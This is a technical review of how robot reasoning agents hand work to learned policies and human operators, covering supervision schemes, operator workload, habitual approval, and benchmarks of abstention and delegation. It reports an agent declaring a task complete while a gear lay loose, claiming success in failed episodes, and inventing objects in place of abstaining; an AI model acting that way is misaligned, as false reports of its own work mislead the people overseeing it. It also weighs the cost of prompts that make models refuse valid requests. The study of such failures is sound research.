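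Engineers can reduce repeated alarms in several ways. Mahato and Ren require two high scores in a row before a warning begins. According to Chen's model card for *AEGIS* (2026), the system cannot switch during the first 20% of an episode, keeps π0.5 in control for at least three chunks, and returns control only after the score falls below a lower threshold. It also limits the number of switches to 5% of the episode's steps, but this limit can never take effect because each switch lasts at least 30 steps and the episode would end first. A more useful limit for a household robot would count alarms at the same stage of a task. If the robot has looked again and the alarm returns as it reaches for the same mug, it should try a different response.

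Caution can do harm even when the robot doesn't stop completely. In Kumar and colleagues' test without any disturbance, making every movement 30% smaller lowered success from 100% to 88.6%, because the arm corrected itself too weakly during difficult grasps. Cutting off a movement partway is riskier still, so AEGIS switches policies only between action chunks.

The best times to check are just before the robot commits to an action, such as closing the gripper, lifting a pot or tilting a bottle, because the arm can usually stop safely at those points. If an alarm goes off while oil is already pouring, a fast, pre-tested reflex should level the bottle and set it down before the reasoning agent decides what to do next.

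## Handing control to a person

Once the robot is in a safe state, the reasoning agent can let a person make the decision or control the movement. In the cup example, a handover always took 10 minutes and always succeeded. In practice, the time it takes and its chance of success depend on what the robot hands over, who receives it, and how many other robots are waiting for the same person.

### What the person receives

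| What the person has to do | Attention | Skill | Time | View of the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a preference ("Which mug?") | A moment | Knowing what they want | Seconds | Often none |
| Give permission ("May I lift this pot?") | Enough to judge the risk | Knowing what the robot can do | Seconds to a minute | The pot, its path and anyone nearby |
| Steer the arm remotely | Full, until the arm is safe | Practice with the controls | Minutes | Live, from angles that show depth and contact |
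| Take over the whole task | Planning as well as movement | Being able to do the task | As long as the task takes | The whole workspace and what the robot has already done |

Asking a person for a preference is different from handing them a decision, but a badly worded message can confuse the two. If a robot holding a metal bowl in front of a microwave says "Is this bowl all right?", the person may think it is asking whether they like the bowl, while the robot takes "yes" as permission to switch the microwave on.

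A remote takeover involves more than steering. The experts who described the process for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said the operator is notified, assesses the situation and takes over once the vehicle is in a safe state. After guiding it past the problem and back to a safe state, the operator requests autonomous driving and keeps watching until the vehicle disconnects. One expert said remote operation is profitable only if operators do other work while they wait, which means they begin each takeover with their mind on something else.

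Some tasks that are easy by hand are also difficult by remote control. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a Siemens robot that packs bags. People normally shake a bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the package, but operators could not do either consistently by remote control. If the controls are the obstacle, someone has to do the job in person.

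Operators also differ in skill. In *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), a pick-and-place task with a dexterous robot hand took operators about 53 seconds on average with ordinary remote control, and their times differed by 18.0 seconds. A takeover method designed for such hands reduced the average to 42.8 seconds and the difference to 5.6 seconds.

Giving control back also takes time. *I See What You Want* (2026) presents a system that infers what the operator is trying to do and lets a VLA finish it. Each inference takes 0.70 to 0.81 seconds, compared with more than 3 seconds for GPT-4o. Many manipulation actions last only a few seconds, so after a delay of more than two seconds the inferred intention may no longer match what the robot is doing.

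### Who decides when to step in

In *human-gated* control, a person watches the robot and takes over when they see fit. In *robot-gated* control, the robot works unwatched and calls for help. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) write that a robot must call for help early enough to prevent failure but selectively enough to limit human effort.

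Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, compared the two arrangements on a simulated arm that had to thread a ring over a cylinder. Their robot-gated method calls a person when either the novelty of the situation, measured by disagreement between copies of the policy, or the estimated risk that the policy will not complete the task is high. The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the method sets each threshold so that only that share of the situations the robot has already met score above it. It returns control to the policy only when the policy's proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is well below the level that triggers a call, so that control does not switch rapidly back and forth.

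| Method | When a person takes over | Success alone | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The person decides | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| SafeDAgger | The robot expects its action to differ from the person's | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | As SafeDAgger, but with longer handovers | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk is high | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

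The LazyDAgger robot gained little from being able to ask a person for help. It succeeded 48% of the time alone and 55% with help, although it asked an average of 1.7 times per successful episode. It must often have asked at the wrong moment, taken back control too early, or not asked at all. The SafeDAgger robot gained far more, but it interrupted its supervisor about four times per successful episode.

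Hoque and colleagues then had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. When participants watched all three and decided when to step in, the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks. With ThriftyDAgger, they completed 9.2, even though participants played a card-matching game between calls. With SafeDAgger, participants intervened 22 times per session and the robots completed 3.0 tasks. In this small study, robot-gated control was better than constant watching only when the robots chose their calls well.

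Robot-gated control fails when the robot does not recognise that it needs help. In changed scenes, for example, INSIGHT's monitor missed more than half of the steps where the robot needed help. A budget for help requests does not solve this, because it sets how often the robot asks regardless of how often it should. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) says that earlier methods need thresholds tuned to the task or a preset intervention rate, and do not adjust as the robot improves.

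The two arrangements can be combined. HG-DAgger, as Wan and colleagues explain, records how uncertain the policy was each time the person took over, and uses those values to set a threshold at which the robot can raise an alarm by itself. The quality of that threshold depends on how well the person timed the takeovers.

### Is a person a safe fallback?

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) calculate when a supervisor should take over from a software agent. They assume that the supervisor is "costly but reliable" and learns of each error promptly. They acknowledge that errors can build up before the takeover if detection is slower. The KnowNo method similarly treats every answer from a person as correct.

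In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of robot errors outside the laboratory, people took an average of 18.81 seconds to react. The standard deviation was 36.56 seconds, so a few very slow reactions probably raised the average. A reaction could be just a remark or a look, and taking over would take longer. A mug that slips from a height of 75 cm reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a person can't be the safeguard against a slip. The robot has to bring itself to a safe state before it calls anyone.

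Different people also step in at different moments. For *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person could step in once per recording. The 11 novices did so significantly earlier than the others, while people who knew more about robots gave the robot time to free itself. Early intervention is sensible if the robot is carrying something that could spill, but it wastes effort if the robot would have recovered. Only five participants were experienced, so the study provides little evidence about differences among experts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that operators need to be able to step in unprompted and that robots should also request help.

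Another problem with human-gated control is that people's attention fades during long periods of watching, which human-factors researchers call the *vigilance decrement*. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, give fatigue as one reason why human-gated control does not scale to large fleets. The robot studies offer only indirect evidence. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, when a robot made several errors, people disengaged in 46% of interactions, for instance by looking at their phones or walking away, but physically stepped in to help in 69%, so some did both. *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) reports that people's reactions weakened as errors continued. Weaker reactions do not mean that people missed the errors, and watching a robot fail repeatedly is different from watching one work flawlessly for hours.

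A person who takes over from a robot without having watched it has to work out what is happening. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) defines *situation awareness* in remote operation as perceiving what matters to the task, understanding what it means, and anticipating what the next command may do. An operator called about a half-cleared table can see the plates in a single image, unless something like a cereal box is blocking the robot's camera. To understand the situation, the operator also needs to know what the robot was attempting, what it has already tried, and why it stopped.

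A prompt, well-informed takeover does not always help either. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised simulated arms during training. They tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while, rather than at the first bad action. Teegavarapu and colleagues judged the takeovers using a separately trained policy that estimates how far the robot is from finishing. By this measure, 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before. The person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections.

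These figures may understate how good people's corrections are. A good correction can look like a mistake if the person grasps an object from the left and the reference policy learned to grasp it from the right. The figures also compare brief stretches of movement, so they don't give the person's success rate $s$ in the cost rule. But they are strong evidence against setting $s$ to 100%.

### Over-reliance and approval by habit

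The closest evidence on over-reliance comes from software. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects. They often remained confident after missing one, even when they had seen how the previous round turned out. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when a visible failure came immediately before the task, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The samples are small, but a single success seems to have been enough to make people less vigilant. The effect could be stronger with a robot, which can succeed hundreds of times in a row.

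Permission requests are especially vulnerable to this because approving them is usually right. The monitor in the household example raised 130 alarms in 1,000 tasks, of which 90 were false and 40 came before real failures. Suppose each alarm leads to a request for permission to continue instead of a full handover. A person who approves every request without looking is right 69% of the time, and all 40 failures go ahead. If each approval takes a minute, the household loses 5,130 minutes, compared with 5,000 with no monitor. With a very reliable robot, nearly every alarm would be false, so approving without looking would almost always seem justified.

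An engineer can measure how carefully people review requests by occasionally sending a harmless one that they should refuse, such as permission to put a clean plate in the bin while the arm stays locked. If people approve most of these, their approvals of real requests carry little information.

### Keeping a person to take the blame

Asking a person to approve a robot's action can shift blame to them even if it makes nothing safer. Critics call a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Suppose an operator has ten seconds to approve lifting a pot, sees it through one partly blocked camera, and answers 30 such requests an hour. If the pot falls, the log will show that the operator authorised the lift, even though they had little chance to judge whether it was safe.

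Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that an available takeover button does not prove that control is effective. They distinguish the person or institution that delegates a task, the operator who monitors it, and the people it affects. In a care home, these could be the management, a worker in another city, and the resident next to the robot. The worker can press the button but may have had no say in how many robots to watch.

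Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as a transfer of authority as well as responsibility. By that definition, a robot hands over control only if the person has the time, view and skill to judge the situation, and if refusing actually stops the robot. Otherwise, the person takes on responsibility without authority. Tomašev and colleagues also note a growing literature that links stress and worse jobs to software that assigns work to people, as in ride-hailing and logistics. A robot that summons people all day could have the same effect.

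The presence of a human supervisor is poor evidence that a robot is safe unless someone has measured which errors the supervisor catches. This is not a reason to go without supervisors.

### One operator and 20 robots

Suppose one operator supports 20 robots, and each robot attempts 30 subtasks an hour, for a total of 600. If the robots hand over 1% of subtasks and each handover takes three minutes, the operator spends 18 minutes of every hour on 6 handovers. At 5%, the 30 handovers would take 90 minutes. The operator can handle at most 20 handovers an hour, or 3.3% of subtasks.

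Even below that limit, calls overlap and robots wait. A standard queueing model gives a rough estimate of the wait. It assumes that calls come at random, handovers vary in length around an average of three minutes, and a waiting robot does no other work.

| Handover rate | Work per hour before queues form | Average wait for the operator | Robots at a standstill, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 minutes | 1 minute | 0.4 |
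| 3% | 54 minutes | 7 minutes | 2.5 |
| 5% | 90 minutes | 18 minutes | 7 |

At 5% the queue stops growing only because a third of the fleet is standing still and making no new calls. The 18-minute wait also changes the right decision. A reasoning agent following the cost rule would attempt the awkward cup instead of handing it over, only because the operator is busy. For a pot of hot oil, it is better to employ more operators or run fewer robots.

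The three minutes must include the time to switch attention. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on a supervisor as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of handovers, $L$ is the delay in switching to the person and back, and $I$ is the time the person spends acting. If the three minutes cover only $I$ and switching takes another minute, the work rises to 24 minutes at 1% and 120 minutes at 5%. Fewer, longer handovers can therefore be less tiring than many short ones.

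False alarms also add to the operators' workload. If the household monitor's 130 alarms per 1,000 tasks applied to these subtasks, the robots would make 78 calls an hour and need almost four operators.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes a similar estimate from measurements of a single robot that practised tasks such as inserting a disk. One operator supporting ten such robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper cautions that these averages do not limit waiting times or simultaneous alerts. Alerts did arrive simultaneously during San Francisco's power cut, and the queueing model above would have underestimated the wait because it assumes that robots call for help independently.

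When several robots ask for help at once, the system has to decide which to help first. *Fleet-DAgger* gives each robot a priority score and sends an available operator to the robot with the highest score. In its simulations with 100 robots, the choice of scoring rule strongly affected how much the fleet achieved per unit of human effort. For household robots, the score should probably reflect how fast the danger is growing, so that a robot beside a hot pan gets help before one that can't find a mug.

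### What companies disclose

The best-known recent claim comes from Nomagic, which makes warehouse robots. In July 2026 the company said it had roughly halved the rate at which its robots get stuck and need a person (Kahn, 2026, *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*). It did this by using a VLA for the most common of those cases at Brack.Alltron, a Swiss online retailer. The claim is Nomagic's own, and Kahn gives no rate before or after. In the example above, halving a 5% rate would reduce the operator's work from 90 minutes to 45 and make the job possible, while halving a 1% rate would save nine minutes.

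Markus Wulfmeier, Nomagic's chief scientist, told Kahn that automation often stops making economic sense if a robot needs a person even once an hour. In the example, a robot needs a person 1.5 times an hour if it hands over 5% of its subtasks, and about once every three hours if it hands over 1%. Nomagic's chief executive puts the required reliability at 99.9%, and the company concedes that its VLAs do not reach this by themselves. Older robotics software around them catches errors and enforces safety.

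Nomagic also says its robots at Brack work night and weekend shifts autonomously. According to Nomagic's *Our Technology*, remote experts monitor the robots around the clock, respond to requests within 15 minutes, and come to the site within 24 hours if necessary. "Autonomous" here means that few people are in the building. A box can wait 15 minutes without harm, but a robot in a kitchen would need a much faster response.

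Other companies also depend on remote help, and *Fleet-DAgger* named Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox as examples in 2022. Waymo's count of long stops during the power cut is unusually detailed, but it covers one exceptional day. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) notes that most VLA results come from controlled laboratory conditions and that long-term reliability metrics are absent. To compare companies, a buyer would need the number of calls per robot-hour, the time per call, and the number of failures that produced no call.

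### Safety standards and the stop button

A revised edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, appeared in February 2025. Reichwein (2026) summarises the changes in *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*. His essay is second-hand and strongly opinionated, and he runs a company in this field. According to Reichwein, the revision dropped the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the application, so the same arm might be safe beside people when it moves sponges and unsafe when it moves knives. The revision also absorbed most of an earlier specification on limiting a robot's force and keeping its speed and distance from people within safe bounds.

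His essay does not describe the standard's requirements for emergency stops or manual control, so an engineer designing a handover would have to get them from the standard itself.

Walking robots are a separate problem, because ISO 10218 assumes a machine that stays upright without power. If someone cuts the power to a humanoid, it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Reichwein writes that the standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, was still a working draft in July 2026.

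Reichwein argues that the layer that can refuse a movement should apply fixed limits without interpreting the situation, since a model that judges whether to stop can be wrong in the same ways as the model it supervises. This is persuasive for speed, force and distance, where engineers can set limits in advance. But a fixed layer can't replace the reasoning agent's routing decision, because a force limit can't detect that the robot has picked up the wrong mug or is carrying a metal bowl to the microwave. A robot needs both, and the person's stop button should act on the fixed layer so that it works even when the reasoning agent detects no problem.

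## Whether reasoning models decline and delegate well

A reasoning agent has to notice when a request makes no sense and when the low-level policy is a poor choice for a subtask. These abilities are separate, since an agent could decline every impossible request and still send the arm to lift a cup that it will probably drop. In separate experiments, models did badly at noticing senseless requests and unevenly at noticing when the policy was a poor choice.

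### Eight kinds of faulty instruction

VLAs almost never stay still when an instruction is impossible, so the reasoning agent has to catch such instructions before delegating. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models do this, using a benchmark called RoboAbstention. They gave each model an image of a scene and an instruction, and told it to respond as the robot.

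Each of the benchmark's 6,069 instructions has something wrong with it, so the model should *abstain*, meaning not carry it out as stated. Refusing, asking a question, and saying that the robot would need to check something first all count as abstaining, so the benchmark doesn't distinguish declining from asking.

The table gives the average abstention rate of six models, calculated from the published counts, and the rate for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, Google's reasoning agent for robots at the time.

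| Problem | Example | Six models | ER 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | 41.3% | 31.7% |
| Personal preference | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 25.0% | 60.3% |
| Contradiction | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 23.7% | 16.6% |
| Missing sensor | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 17.9% | 19.6% |
| Vague wording | "Move that over there" | 12.0% | 2.6% |
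| False premise | "Turn off the monitor", which is already off | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| Physical impossibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Several matching objects | "Move the wooden block", with several blocks in view | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| All instructions | | 20.5% | 16.5% |

The 1,250 images come from five existing robotics datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each image, with their colours, sizes and states, and suggested objects that were absent. Fixed rules then searched these lists for problems, such as two objects of the same kind or an object too big for a container, and filled in one of 171 sentence templates to produce an instruction. Anyone can check an instruction against the list that produced it, but a mistake in the list can make a sensible instruction count as faulty.

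GPT-5.4 Mini classified each response as acting or abstaining. Its labels matched human labels on 97.5% of 200 test responses, so classification errors cannot explain rates this low.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions, and the worst, Qwen 3.5 27B, on 9.2%. Google's specialised robotics model did much worse than a general-purpose model from the same company. It was also inconsistent, usually abstaining when it could not determine someone's favourite drink but hardly ever when it could not determine what "that" referred to.

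Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini sort GPT-5.4's wrong responses by type. In the largest group, with 964 responses, the model picked one plausible object and carried on as if the person had named it. In another 430, it invented an object, such as a red card beside a box, and described picking it up.

More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 Mini abstain. It abstained on 14.2% of instructions with no reasoning, 14.8% with a little, 11.6% with a medium amount and 9.8% with a lot. Abstention fell most for vaguely worded instructions, from 17.7% with no reasoning to 5.1% with a lot. Yeke and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons more finds a workaround instead of concluding that it should stop. They varied the amount of reasoning only for this model, but note that the same pattern appeared in earlier abstention benchmarks.

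### What changes when the prompt allows abstaining

The standard prompt told the model to describe how it would complete the task and did not mention abstaining. For a subset of 1,000 instructions, Yeke and colleagues added to the prompt a list of situations in which the robot should abstain, worked examples, or both.

| Prompt | ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| List of situations | 90.8% | 88.3% |
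| Worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

A change this large from a few lines of text suggests that the models could already recognise most of the problems but tended to act anyway. However, the list names the same eight kinds of problem that the researchers used to build the benchmark, and a robot in a home would also meet problems that are not on the list.

A bigger limitation is that every instruction in the benchmark's test set is faulty, so a model that always abstained would score 100%. The worked examples include one valid request, to pick up a blue sponge. None of the reported experiments, including those in the appendix, measures how often a prompted model refuses a valid instruction.

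The missing figure, how often the best prompt makes the model stop for valid requests, could decide whether that prompt is worth using. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests in a home are faulty. ER 1.6 would stop for about 9 of them with the standard prompt and about 47 with the best one. If the best prompt also made it stop for 10% of the 950 valid requests, that would add 95 needless interruptions, about twice the number of justified ones.

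With the times from the cup example, and assuming that acting on a faulty request always wastes 50 minutes, the prompt would still save time if each interruption were a two-minute question. If each were a ten-minute handover, the prompt would stop saving time once the model refused more than about 16% of valid requests. In practice the limit would be lower, because acting on many faulty requests does little harm. For example, a robot that tries to turn off a monitor that is already off may waste only a few seconds.

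### Why some of the "failures" may be sensible

The 2.6% rate for several matching objects is the hardest result in the benchmark to interpret, though it looks like the worst. If two identical red bowls are on the table and someone says "pick up the red bowl", either will probably do, so asking which one would be a needless interruption. The rules that generated these instructions select objects that can't be distinguished by their visible attributes, so some of the instructions probably involve interchangeable objects. The results for personal preferences are easier to interpret because the objects differ and the choice depends on the person.

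The scoring of searches is also debatable. Under the judge's instructions, "I don't see a coffee mug. I would first scan the area" counts as abstaining. But in 287 of GPT-5.4's failures, the model proposed to search for an object and pick it up once found. If the sugar is in a closed cupboard, the robot should look for it and then delegate. The test can't reward this because it provides only a single photograph and no further interaction, so the search never happens.

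Yeke and colleagues' "missing capability" category covers only missing sensors. They assume a robot with a camera and a gripper, so the category contains requests that require smell, hearing or a sense of temperature, but none that require a movement the policy hasn't learned. The experiments involve no low-level policy, so a high score would not be evidence that a model can tell which cups its robot can lift.

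The results also predate Gemini Robotics ER 2, the successor to ER 1.6. The new model could be much better at this or no better, so the 16.5% may not describe current robots.

### When a frontier model can call a policy

To study delegation, researchers need an agent that can choose not to delegate. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control of a simulated robot with two arms and a movable base. EBench has 26 tasks, including loading a dishwasher, putting a peg in a hole and serving as a shop checkout. The study covers 510 test episodes.

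In one version, the agent moved the robot by itself, specifying positions for the grippers and base. In the other, it could also call a learned policy for up to 300 simulation steps (ten seconds of robot time). The policy was either π0.5 or InternW0-Δ, a *world action model*, which learns to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. Both policies had been trained on demonstrations of these tasks.

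| Success rate | All tasks | Short tasks | Long tasks | High-precision tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46.7% | 73.2% | 27.3% | 11.3% |
| π0.5 alone | 41.4% | 52.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| InternW0-Δ alone | 49.2% | 59.1% | 42.0% | 16.3% |
| Agent with π0.5 | 53.0% | 70.5% | 40.2% | 7.5% |
| Agent with InternW0-Δ | 56.0% | 77.3% | 40.4% | 12.5% |

Overall, the agent did better with a policy than either did alone. Delegation also cut the cost of the agent's computation from $16.82 per success to about $5. On high-precision tasks, though, each combination did worse than its policy did alone.

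Yao and colleagues conclude that adding a policy helps more when the policy is more competent, but that the agent does not delegate according to that competence. Across tasks, the improvement over the agent alone correlated strongly with how much better the policy was than the agent (0.77 for π0.5 and 0.68 for InternW0-Δ). The share of steps that the agent delegated correlated only weakly with the policy's success rate (0.31 and 0.23, neither statistically significant). The agent still delegated 60% of the steps to π0.5 on the seven tasks that the policy completed at most 10% of the time, compared with 71% on the eleven it completed at least half the time.

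### A different measure of good delegation

These two comparisons measure competence differently. The first subtracts the agent's success rate from the policy's, and the second uses only the policy's success rate. An agent choosing between a policy and its own control should compare both success rates. For example, if the policy succeeds 30% of the time and the agent never does, the agent should delegate.

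Using the difference for both comparisons changes the result. Across the 26 tasks, the correlation between delegation and the policy's advantage over the agent is about 0.53 for π0.5 and 0.70 for InternW0-Δ, calculated from the success rates and delegated shares that Yao and colleagues list for each task. Neither correlation is likely to be due to chance. The agent tended to delegate more when the policy's advantage was larger.

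The agent delegated 73–74% of the steps in long tasks and 54–58% in short ones, and the policies happened to have the advantage in long tasks. An agent that delegated more in longer tasks, whichever was better, would produce much the same correlation between delegation and the policies' advantage, so the correlation doesn't prove that the agent knew whether it or the policy was better.

The seven tasks on which π0.5 was weak also count less against the agent than they seem to. The agent alone completed them only 14% of the time on average, so taking control back would rarely have helped. For most of these tasks, calling a person would have been the right decision, but EBench doesn't offer that option.

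Individual tasks show clearer successes and mistakes. These are the results with InternW0-Δ.

| Task | Agent alone | Policy alone | Together | Steps delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacup and teapot | 85% | 45% | 55% | 49% |
| Glasses into their case | 20% | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| Dishwasher | 5% | 85% | 75% | 88% |
| Peg in hole | 20% | 10% | 0% | 63% |
| Shop | 0% | 60% | 5% | 83% |

The teacup task is the clearest case of wrong delegation. The agent could usually put a teacup on its saucer and a teapot on a tray by itself, but it handed about half of the work to a policy that was much worse at the task. With π0.5, its success rate fell even further, to 30%.

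With the glasses and the dishwasher, the agent was right to delegate nearly everything. In the shop task, it also chose the right component for most of the work, but the result was still very poor. Working alone, InternW0-Δ needs 4,161 to 4,876 of the 5,000 available steps to finish this task, so any dropped object or failed handover between the arms uses up the little time it has to spare.

Yao and colleagues also calculate that picking the better component for each task in hindsight would have raised overall success from 53.0% to 56.2% with π0.5 and from 56.0% to 60.8% with InternW0-Δ. The real benefit of perfect choices would be smaller, because each success rate being compared comes from at most 20 episodes, and picking the higher of two uncertain rates tends to select one that was raised by luck. However, this calculation allows only one choice per task, and an agent that chose well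 at every step might do better.

### Failing without stopping

EBench also contains some evidence about declining during a task, because the agent could end an episode early and report failure. With InternW0-Δ, the agent failed in 226 episodes. It kept going until it ran out of steps in 178 of them, stopped and reported failure in 33, and claimed success in 13.

All 33 of those reports mentioned a lost object, such as one that had fallen out of reach, as did all 24 with π0.5. The agent never stopped on the grounds that a peg needed more precision than it or the policy had. Its instructions did not ask it to consider this, and a failed attempt in a simulator does no damage, so it had little reason to stop early. In a kitchen, an agent that persisted like this could break something.

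### What gets lost when control changes hands

In EBench, the agent gives a reason each time it calls the policy, such as aligning a gear with its shaft, but the policy never receives that reason. On every call, it gets the original instruction for the whole task, the camera images, and the robot's position. The calling function has a field for an instruction, but the prompt requires the agent to leave it empty.

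As a result, when the agent tries to delegate one step, the policy attempts the whole task from wherever the robot is. In one episode, the agent called π0.5 to check that a gear stayed in place while the hand withdrew, but the policy cannot check anything or report back. The agent then looked at one overview image and declared the task complete, although the gear lay loose on the board.

Information also gets lost when the policy returns control to the agent. A policy segment often ends with an object in one gripper. The agent receives new images and the width of each gripper, but its next command often moves the other arm without telling the holding gripper to stay closed. This happened 338 times after π0.5 had control and 316 times after InternW0-Δ did.

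In 17% and 19% of these cases, the agent lost its grip or reported a problem within two further calls. When the agent had made the movements itself and then gave no command to an arm that was holding an object, the rates were 6.5% and 9.9%. In four episodes of a task that involves moving detergent bottles, the robot failed this way with InternW0-Δ after succeeding without any policy.

The agent could delegate to the right policy at the right time and still drop the bottle when it takes back control, so these failures don't come from choosing the wrong component. An engineer could prevent many of these failures with a simple rule that keeps a gripper closed until someone explicitly opens it.

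### Routing written into code

Most reasoning agents choose a route while the robot is working. In *Toward Agentic Robotics*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) mainly studied a vision-language model that instead writes a program before the test. The robot then runs the program without calling the model again. The program can detect objects, move the gripper to a calculated position, or call a VLA with a short instruction such as "pick up the red cube". The study covers 267 simulated tasks and over 470,000 attempts.

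On LIBERO-PRO, whether it was best to call the VLA depended on which model wrote the program as well as on the VLA itself. The VLA, π0.5, completes over 95% of the original tasks but only about a quarter when the objects are in new positions. Calling it still helped Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three at writing such code, did better when it used 3D measurements to move the gripper directly.

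A VLA that performs poorly may still be the best option for a weaker reasoning model, because the policy should be compared with the alternative. Sensor quality also matters, since calculated movements need accurate depth measurements, while a VLA can correct small errors as it goes.

A program's first version was often poor. Lai and colleagues let the model revise it using failures from training episodes (ten by default). They kept a revision only if it raised success on those episodes. In the comparison they highlight, success rose from 50.3% before any revision to 88.9% after four rounds and 91.7% after eight. Most of the gain remained when the model received only a log of actions and whether each attempt had succeeded.

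The revised programs made sensible choices about when to delegate to the VLA. On tasks the VLA had been trained for, they handed it nearly all the work. On tasks with unfamiliar positions or goals, they gave it more specific instructions or used calculated movements. On one set of changed tasks, success rose from 23.6% with the VLA alone to 97.5% with programs written by Opus. On the standard LIBERO tasks, where π0.5 already succeeded 97.2% of the time, the programs made almost no difference.

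An engineer can also use a record of past success to decide when to call the reasoning model during a task, limiting expensive calls to the harder tasks. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks, calling it at every step helped mainly where the program had succeeded in fewer than half of its training episodes, and added little where it had succeeded in at least 85%.

Reasoning models can evidently step in too readily, as well as delegate too readily. When the reasoning model took over once after a failure signal, it disrupted more attempts that would have succeeded than it rescued from failure, and weaker models took over too often. When the model instead recovered one step at a time, checking the result of each action, success on the kitchen tasks rose from 65.6% to 77.3%.

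### What the planner needs to know about its VLA

An earlier Google DeepMind study, *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), changed one part of a two-layer robot at a time. The planner could not move the arm itself, so it only decided which command to give the VLA next. Most tests used a simulated two-armed robot, with planners from the Gemini 2.5 series.

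| Success rate | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks with indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% |
| Simple two-layer system | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% |
| Best two-layer system | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% |

The best system had a planner that reasons before answering, a detector for finished subtasks, text descriptions of the scene, and notes from earlier attempts. In simulation, it also received data on which objects were touching, which a camera can't reliably supply. On a real robot without this data, it put 12 of 15 pieces of fruit on the right plates, compared with 9 for the simple system and 3 for the VLA alone.

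Hu and colleagues first ran the robot through ten episodes of the same task, then had a vision-language model summarise which commands the vision-language-action model (VLA) could carry out. Giving this summary to the planner raised success. Giving it a history of the current episode made little difference, and a summary of that history was neutral or slightly harmful. This suggests that the planner lacks general knowledge of what its VLA can do, and that a few minutes of the current task don't provide it.

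Planners were also bad at predicting how long the VLA would take. When they estimated the duration of each command and waited that long before checking, the robot did worse than when it used a fixed timer or a completion detector. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the same command can take the VLA a different amount of time on each attempt.

Reasoning before answering improved performance on every type of task in this study, whereas more reasoning made GPT-5.4 Mini abstain less often in RoboAbstention. These results are compatible because all of the robot tasks in this study were possible, so a planner that looked harder for a way to proceed was usually right to do so. When an instruction is faulty, the same persistence leads the planner to invent an object or try a pointless workaround. An engineer who chooses a planner by task success may therefore get one that is worse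 at stopping.

Model size had almost no effect in a second set of tests with Qwen3-VL planners. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded 76.0% of the time, and one eight times larger succeeded 73.3% of the time. But Lai and colleagues found that stronger models gave larger gains, probably because their models had a harder task. They had to write a program that finds objects, measures positions and handles failures, while the Qwen3-VL planners had the fairly easy task of choosing the next short command from a few obvious candidates.

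### Three explanations for poor delegation

The EBench results fit any of three explanations for why an agent might delegate badly: it has no record of what the policy can do, it has no good way to tell the policy what to do, or it delegates by default.

The EBench prompt, as Yao and colleagues reproduce it, contains no success rates for the policy, and the agent starts every episode without memory of earlier ones. It can learn that π0.5 performs poorly on peg tasks only by watching it fail, when much of the time may already be gone. The best evidence that such knowledge helps comes from Hu and colleagues' study, where the planner benefited from notes on earlier attempts. But that planner had to delegate everything, so the notes can only have improved its commands, and the result does not show that an agent with a choice would delegate less to a weak policy.

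The program revisions in Lai and colleagues' study come closer to testing delegation, because the revised programs chose between the VLA and other tools. But the revisions also changed other things, including how the programs found objects, worded their instructions and handled failures. Some of the gain certainly came from better code, and the published averages don't separate that effect from the effect of better routing.

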